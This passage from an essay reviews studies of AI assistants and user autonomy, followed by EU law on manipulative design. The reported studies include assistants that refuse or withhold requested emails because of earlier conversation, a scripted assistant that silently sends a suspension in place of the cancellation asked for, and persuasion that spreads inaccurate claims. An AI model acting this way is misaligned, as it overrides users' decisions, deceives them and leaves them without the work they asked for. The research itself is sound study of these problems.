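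The researchers allow that a robust desire to defer may also explain the high ratings. Some deference is reasonable, and their definition permits it. Under that definition, a woman is not disempowered if she has an assistant write to her landlord and the letter expresses exactly what she thinks. Their measure could still flag the exchange if the letter dealt with something she cared about and she left most of it to the assistant. The definition is thus close to success-based autonomy, since it depends on whether beliefs, judgments and actions turned out right by the person's own values, while the measure tests for missing deliberation. The researchers measured it this way because a transcript shows delegation but usually doesn't show a person's values.

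The researchers also examined user feedback from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that moderate or severe potential became more common, particularly after May 2025. They do not claim to know the cause. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the people who leave feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust assistants more.

### Assistants that hold a user to her earlier direction

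Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied "relational schema lock-in", in which an assistant lets its accumulated understanding of a user override her current instruction without her authorization. This is the opposite error to agreeing too readily, which gives too much weight to what a user says now. Carroll and colleagues had shown that lock-in can be the best policy for a system that maximizes initial reward. Yang looked for something similar in existing assistants.

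Yang first collected 118 public reports from users. In one, a user asked for one last image prompt, and the assistant refused, listing all the images he had already tried that day and saying that he was procrastinating. In another, an assistant refused to write a complete piece of code because the programmer had told it at the start of the project that he wanted to learn the architecture himself. The programmer was delighted. Yang does not count this as lock-in, because the programmer had asked for the restriction. The reports show that such exchanges happen but not how often, since people post about the ones they find striking.

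Yang then tested six models in a controlled scenario. A simulated executive who had removed a senior engineer, Alex, four months earlier discussed the decision with the model for ten rounds. In some runs he stood by the decision, in others he wavered, and in others he came to see it as a mistake. He then asked for a text that went against the direction of the conversation, without giving a reason for the change. If he had stood by the decision or wavered, he asked for an email offering Alex his job back, and if he had come to regret it, he asked for an announcement that the company would hire someone from outside. Each model went through each version 15 times.

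In a second scenario, a founder talked through taking her company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Some models wrote that she was pausing or delaying the plan, which is a different decision.

| Model | Alex: wrote the text (of 45) | Alex: texts with unrequested changes | Company: wrote her decision / wrote a different one / withheld the email (of 15) |
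|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 of 26 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 of 34 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 of 44 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 8 of 44 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the company) | 45 | 9 of 45 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

The models' behavior depended on the earlier conversation. When Yang gave five of them the requests about Alex without it, they wrote all 130 texts. Most of the unrequested changes were milder than those in the founder's emails, such as an added apology to Alex. When the executive later invited the models' opinions, they took a position based on the conversation in 268 of 270 responses, even when they had written the text without objecting. The models therefore differed much more in whether they acted on a view unasked than in whether they gave one when asked.

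Claude's behaviour in the Alex scenario fits poorly with Anthropic's rule that Claude may object but should respect the user's decision. In 38 of the 41 runs in which it withheld the email, it asked the executive to explain or reconsider instead of refusing outright. This is close to Lang's recommendation that an adviser ask for more explanation when a change is abrupt and poorly motivated. But a person who sets up Lang's adviser has chosen to have her reasons questioned, whereas the executive had only asked for an email. The result covers only Claude's first response, so he might have got the email by insisting.

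### Sending a letter one did not ask for

Yang's last study tested how these responses affect people. In July 2026, 360 American adults imagined investing $10,000 in a startup and worked with an assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. Later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All participants then chose to withdraw completely and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies and randomly assigned participants to one of six versions.

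When the assistant wrote the cancellation letter as asked, 88.3 percent of participants sent it. When it first questioned or resisted the decision, between 47 and 60 percent sent a letter, and all of those letters cancelled the investment. In another version, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment and kept it pending, without mentioning the change. In that group of 60, 52 people (86.7 percent) sent a letter, but 45 (75 percent) sent the suspension and only 7 sent a cancellation. Participants rated this assistant about as low for questioning their decision as the one that had done what they asked.

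Of the 45 people who sent the suspension, 11 said afterward that they wanted to cancel. They are the clearest victims, since they sent something other than what they say they wanted. The other 34 said they now wanted to suspend. Some may have read the letter and found suspending a better idea, while others may have adopted the decision because they had already sent it. Yang asked only after they had sent it, so the results cannot distinguish between these explanations. Many participants were not firmly set on cancelling in any case. Even among those whose assistant complied, 43 percent ended up preferring to suspend, compared with 70 percent of those who received the substituted letter.

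Whether the substituted letter violates the preference-protection standard depends on which of the participant's earlier preferences is used for comparison. The letter fails to carry out her instruction to cancel, but it partly satisfies the preference she had when she recommended the startup to others, because it keeps the investment alive. Anyone who says an assistant should protect a user's initial preferences therefore has to specify whether "initial" means before the latest reply or before the whole relationship. Yang chooses the latest permissible instruction, without assuming that it reflects a stable or wise preference. The assistant can then have a reason, based on what it remembers, to ask whether the user means the instruction, but it has no authority to decide for her.

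Asking also has a drawback. When the assistant asked participants whether they wanted to hear its view or go ahead directly, only 60.7 percent sent the letter, about the same as when it openly resisted. Whether this is a loss depends on why the others didn't send it. Of the 37 who chose to hear the assistant's view, 68 percent ended up preferring to suspend, compared with 42 percent of the 24 who went ahead. But people who were already unsure may have been more likely to ask for advice. Yang recommends saving such questions for decisions with high enough stakes, and telling users outside the document when a draft departs from what they requested.

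Under OpenAI's revised rules on context, according to Mowshowitz, the model should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request. It should also work such information in silently or naturally when possible. This makes conversation smoother, but Yang's participants seem to have had trouble noticing unannounced influence. Yang tested models released before this revision, so the results do not show whether the revision helps.

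### AI agents that respond to nudges

An assistant that acts for a user online also has to deal with other people's choice architecture. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested whether nudges designed for people work on AI agents that operate websites by reading the screen and clicking. They sent 3,600 agents, based on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to a simulated grocery store. Each agent shopped for a meal with friends and chose between two options for each of six products, which gave 21,600 choices in total.

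A third of the agents saw no nudge. For another third, the store had already selected one product in each pair. For the rest, it labeled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product the nudge favored, so that agents unaffected by it would choose that product half the time. They also switched off reasoning, the intermediate steps a model works through before it acts, for half the agents and set it high for the other half.

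| Condition | Chose the favored product, no reasoning | Chose the favored product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | About 50% | About 50% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Customer satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

More reasoning made agents somewhat less likely to accept the preselected product and slightly more likely to follow the label. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which nudges work on an agent but doesn't make it robust to nudging. Reasoning had a small effect compared with the nudges, which moved choices by at least 36 points in every case.

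It is harder to say whether the agents made mistakes. They had instructions to select "your preferred product" but no information about what the user liked. Choosing the milk that other customers were most satisfied with was therefore reasonable, and the researchers class this label as a nudge that gives the shopper something to reflect on. Accepting whatever the store has preselected is harder to justify. The experiment would be more alarming if the user had asked for the cheapest coffee and a label had led the agent to buy a more expensive one.

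Sellers may already be adapting to such agents. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, examined more than six million product listings on the online marketplace Etsy. They had one model decide whether to select or pass over each listing, and measured how much the listing's text helped a second model predict that decision. This measure of machine-usable information rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, more than 40 percent of the largest possible increase. A study with people found little or no change in how much information the listings gave human readers.

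Clearer text can also make a product easier to reject, so the rise does not mean that agents select more products. Sellers may not have intended it either, since they may have copied successful listings without knowing why those listings succeeded. Frey and Ethayarajh found that listings with more machine-usable information had more reviews, a rough sign of sales, but only after ChatGPT's release. The data are observational, so something else could explain both the added information and the reviews.

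A nudge of this kind is hard for the user to discover. A diner can notice that the salads are at eye level, but a person reading an Etsy listing may see nothing that would sway her in the wording that led her agent to buy. Her own deliberation does not explain the purchase, and the agent's reasoning cannot replace it. She exercised what Sunstein calls second-order agency by deciding to delegate, but she meant to leave the choice to her agent and may in effect have left it to the seller. If she first writes down that she wants fair-trade coffee for less than $12, she can check the purchase against that earlier preference without knowing how the website influenced the agent.

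### A persuader that supplies the reasons

The same thought provides the best defense of protecting preferences in conversations. Critics of the standard rely on a person's own deliberation to distinguish legitimate influence from manipulation. But an assistant can steer that deliberation by supplying the facts she weighs, suggesting which questions matter and answering every doubt with a new argument. A hospital can similarly steer patients' thinking by showing them only favorable statistics.

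*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) provides evidence that this worry is realistic. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion raised the models' persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and the choice of instructions raised it by up to 27 percent. Both had larger effects than tailoring the arguments to the individual. These methods worked largely by getting the models to present more information, and when they increased persuasiveness, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

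These persuaders could change people's minds without bypassing their reasoning, by giving them many factual claims to consider, some of which were wrong. The result would pass a test based only on whether a participant weighed reasons. The experiments measured attitudes to political issues, though, and someone's career or religion is harder to change than her opinion of a policy.

A preference that a person held beforehand offers a check on persuasion because the persuader had no part in forming it. Suppose a voter writes down in the morning that she supports a new bus lane, and why. In the evening, after an hour with a chatbot, she opposes it. She can see from her note how far she has moved and which of her reasons she has dropped, although it does not prove that she was right in the morning. Without the note, she may believe she always had doubts. In an experiment that Buijsman and colleagues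 cite, few people noticed that their writing assistant was biased, which suggests that memory alone is a poor safeguard.

The reply is that teaching and good argument would fail the same check. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a chatbot answer the evidence people gave for a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. If a participant had wanted to keep campaigning for the theory and no longer did, the conversation failed to protect her initial preference. The warnings that changed Jonathan's mind about his phone also failed to protect his, as does any course that gives a student a new interest.

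Appealing to ideal preferences does not settle the matter, because someone has to judge what an informed person would think, and a persuader will usually be willing to make that judgment.

The defense is stronger if a departure from an earlier preference counts as a reason to examine the conversation, not as proof that something went wrong. The voter can check whether the chatbot's claims were true, what it left out, and whether anyone was paying for her to change her mind. On this view, the answers determine whether the influence was acceptable. A good teacher's student could ask the same questions and would find little to object to. But the voter could not make these checks after every conversation, and Yang's experiment suggests that an assistant that stops to ask can interrupt people who had good reason to go ahead.

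The check also misses influence that reinforces a preference instead of changing it. *Who's in Charge?* reports that assistants most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought. In some of the severe cases, users already suspected that someone was watching them. The assistant treated technical glitches and coincidences as evidence, using words like "CONFIRMED", and the suspicion grew into an elaborate story of persecution. Comparing such a user's views before and after might show only that she had become surer of what she already believed.

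## European rules on manipulative design

Anthropic and OpenAI write the rules for their own assistants and can change them at any time. Companies that deal with people in the European Union also have to obey laws against manipulative design. Three of these laws combine, in different ways, tests of whether a design impairs people's ability to decide, whether it changes what they would otherwise have decided, and whether it causes harm.

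### Three provisions and their elements

The oldest of these rules is the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which covers how businesses treat consumers before, during and after a sale. Under its general rule, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence (the care a trader can reasonably be expected to show) and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behavior, or is likely to. A practice materially distorts behavior if it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision and thereby causes "a transactional decision that he would not have taken otherwise". Keeping a product and doing nothing both count as transactional decisions. The European Commission lists two later amendments to the directive, and neither changed this definition.

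Impairment is a weaker test of deliberation than Enoch's. It depends on whether a person was able to make an informed decision, while Enoch requires that her own control explain what she did. A shopper who could easily have compared prices but didn't bother was still able to make an informed decision.

The other part resembles a test of initial preferences, except that it compares her decision with the one she would have made without the practice. Even someone like Thomas, who had no preference beforehand, would have decided something. If a trader hides a fee, the test compares her decision with what she would have done had she known about it, which is close to an ideal preference with only the information corrected. If a trader obstructs a customer who has decided to leave, the test compares the outcome with her initial preference.

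Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, comes closest to a test of deliberation alone. Online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, may not use the design of their interfaces to deceive or manipulate people. Nor may they use designs that in some other way materially weaken or distort people's ability to make "free and informed decisions". An authority does not have to show that anyone decided differently or suffered harm. But the article excludes practices covered by the 2005 directive or the EU's data protection law.

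Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act requires the most. It prohibits companies from selling, deploying or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behavior materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- This causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
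- The result is significant harm to them or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *Prohibited practices* that all the conditions must be met. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a system that aims to distort behavior but fails would meet them, because one condition requires only an aim, while the next refers to a decision that people take.

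The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left this provision unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5, covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

| Element | 2005 directive, general rule | DSA, Article 25 | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) |
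|---|---|---|---|
| Improper method | A lack of professional diligence | Deception or manipulation is enough, but not necessary | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques |
| Impaired ability to decide | Required | Required if the interface does not deceive or manipulate | Required |
| A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Required, but likelihood is enough | Not required | Required |
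| Harm | No separate requirement | Not required | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |

### What the combinations permit

The directive requires both impairment and a changed decision, which avoids the objection that protecting initial preferences makes ordinary influence look like a threat. Suppose a phone company had produced the warnings that stopped Jonathan from talking while driving, and he canceled his hands-free package as a result. The warnings would have changed his decision, but accurate warnings improve a person's ability to decide. The directive's preamble likewise allows brand differentiation and incentives that influence consumers without impairing their ability to make an informed decision.

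The same combination does not cover most of what worries Enoch. The kosher diner knows that he may have bacon and can easily find it, so it would be hard to say that his ability to decide is appreciably impaired. This limit seems right for a law that imposes fines, and Enoch himself doubts that every shortfall in autonomy wrongs someone.

The harm requirement makes the AI Act more lenient toward well-meant deception than consumer law is. The assistant that persuades Alice to eat better by showing her a fabricated study uses a deceptive technique that prevents her from making an informed decision and changes what she eats. But if the new diet does her good and hurts nobody, Article 5(1)(a) does not apply. A trader who used the same study to sell her vegetables would probably break the 2005 directive, even if the vegetables were good for her.

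The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the prohibition applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" might suggest that an authority has to prove intent. This matters for systems like Bob's feed, which could learn to convert him without any developer wanting that.

### How an authority shows impairment

No one can observe what a consumer would have decided if a trader had not used a particular practice. Under the 2005 directive, national courts and authorities use their own judgment to decide how a typical consumer would react, taking account of earlier rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. They imagine someone "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". They do not need a statistical estimate like Goldin and Reck's, because the European Parliament and Council state in the preamble that the average consumer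 test "is not a statistical test".

Other rules in the directive make the case easier to prove. An authority can stop a practice without evidence of actual loss, intention or negligence, and can prohibit one that a trader is about to start. It can also require a trader to back up a factual claim, and treat the claim as false if the evidence is missing or too weak. For example, EDRi's *New research shows online platforms use manipulative design to influence users* reports that the retailer Shein showed shoppers a fake timer that made a discount appear to be running out. An authority could ask Shein to show that the discount ended when the timer did. If Shein couldn't, the authority would still have to judge whether a typical shopper was likely to buy something because of the timer.

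This makes the rule workable, but outcomes depend heavily on how careful a judge expects people to be. If she thinks a reasonably observant shopper ignores countdown timers, the trader may win even though timers work on many real customers. The directive partly allows for this by having the court judge some practices by their effect on an average member of a particular group. This applies when the practice is likely to distort only that group's behavior, the group is identifiable and especially vulnerable to the practice because of age, infirmity or credulity, and the trader could have foreseen the effect.

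For the largest platforms, the Commission can also rely on Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which concern a service's systemic risks. These articles apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, as the DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) explains. The University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) connects the Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok with these risks, and describes the findings as focused on how platforms can control users' behavior and engagement through design. An authority that argues from risk can consider an interface's likely effects on users in general, without asking what any one user would otherwise have done. Because the findings were preliminary, they are better evidence of the Commission's approach than of what a court would accept.

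### A subscription that is hard to cancel

Suppose Nora starts a free trial of a film service with one tap, and pays €12 a month once it ends. In January she decides to cancel. She has to click through six screens and then phone during office hours. She gives up twice before getting through in April. By then she has paid another €36 for a service she did not want and would not have wanted on reflection, and her own deliberation does not explain why she kept paying.

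The 2005 directive fits her case best. It prohibits aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair a consumer's "freedom of choice or conduct" and so lead her to make a decision she otherwise would not have made. Keeping the subscription is such a decision. In judging whether a practice is aggressive, a court must consider any "onerous or disproportionate" barriers to ending a contract.

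The company's one good argument is that Nora is well informed. The directive defines undue influence as using a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits someone's ability to make an *informed* decision. In Engelen and Nys's terms, Nora has set her own end, and the website blocks only her attempt to achieve it. An authority could reply that the directive explicitly lists barriers to cancellation, which would be pointless if they mattered only to people who were confused. It could add that freedom of conduct covers carrying out a decision as well as reaching one. I think most courts would find this reply stronger than the company's argument, but companies often settle before a court rules. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an earlier EU dispute over canceling Amazon Prime memberships, in which Amazon gave way.

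Article 25 of the DSA does not apply to Nora's subscription because it excludes practices that the directive already covers, even though EDRi notes that the article mentions accounts that are hard to delete. Article 25 still protects people whom consumer law does not, such as small businesses that sell through an online marketplace.

The AI Act would apply only if the company used an AI system, such as a chatbot that falsely told Nora she would lose films she had bought. That would be deceptive and could change her decision, but losing €36 is hardly significant harm. The provision also mentions harm to groups, but its wording does not make clear whether many small losses, such as €36 for each of a million customers, add up to significant harm.

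### A savings default

The 2005 directive probably does not apply to an employer that enrolls its staff in a retirement plan, because the employer is not selling them anything. A bank's default is a better test case. Suppose a bank moves €50 a month from each new customer's current account into a free savings account in her name. It explains this on the opening screen, and she can stop the transfers with one tap.

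The default changes many customers' decisions, because they will save money they would not have saved otherwise. It would probably still comply with the directive, since customers know about the transfers and can easily stop them. Even if the bank relies on their inertia, customers who leave the transfers running have everything they need to make an informed decision, and the directive protects their ability to make one whether or not they use it. The DSA does not apply to a bank that is not an online platform, and an openly explained default uses none of the techniques in the AI Act.

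Harm to the customer would not by itself change this result. If the transfer left her short of rent, she would be worse off, but the bank would not have impaired her ability to decide.

The bank's good intentions still would not excuse a worse design. If it charged €5 a month and mentioned the fee only deep in its terms, it would be hiding information that customers need. The directive also prohibits inertia selling, in which a trader supplies something nobody ordered and expects payment. Falsely claiming that most of the bank's customers saved €200 a month could break the rule on misleading practices, even if everyone who believed the claim ended up better off.

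### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed to replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that would apply directly in all 27 member states. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) keeps the substance of the directive and adds rules on manipulative and addictive design, among other things. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) reports that the EU's 450 million consumers are expected to save up to €13.7 billion a year, or about €30 each.

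Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that this resembles Article 25 of the DSA but covers every trader with an online interface. Article 10 also refers to consumers' economic behavior, while Article 25 refers to people's ability to make free and informed decisions. If the directive's definition of material distortion carries over, an authority that cannot show deception or manipulation would again have to show both impairment and a changed decision.

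The proposal would make that unnecessary for many common designs. It includes a blacklist of designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could extend the list without new legislation. Stanciuc cites a count of ten, including false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. Breaking any of the new digital rules would also count as unfair in itself. Nora's case would no longer depend on whether six screens amount to undue influence, because a free trial could not turn into a paid subscription without her active acceptance, and she could cancel online in a few clicks.

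Fixed rules are easier to enforce, but they can prohibit harmless designs. A ban on pre-ticked extras might apply to the bank's savings account if it carried even a small, clearly stated fee that most customers were happy to pay.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the Commission's power to extend the blacklist, but think it should cover offline practices too. They also welcome a clarification that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. This would help with apps that take users' time instead of their money, because an authority could treat another hour of scrolling as a decision the user would not otherwise have taken. They leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when AI agents are involved. EUbusiness reports that the proposal would give people clear rights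 when they use an agent to buy things.

As of mid-November 2026, the European Parliament and the Council had not taken positions on the proposal, so its wording may change. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover in the largest cases.

The proposal would also let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use. This would protect someone who has decided she scrolls too much and looks for a way to stop, but the features would stay on for anyone who never opens the settings.
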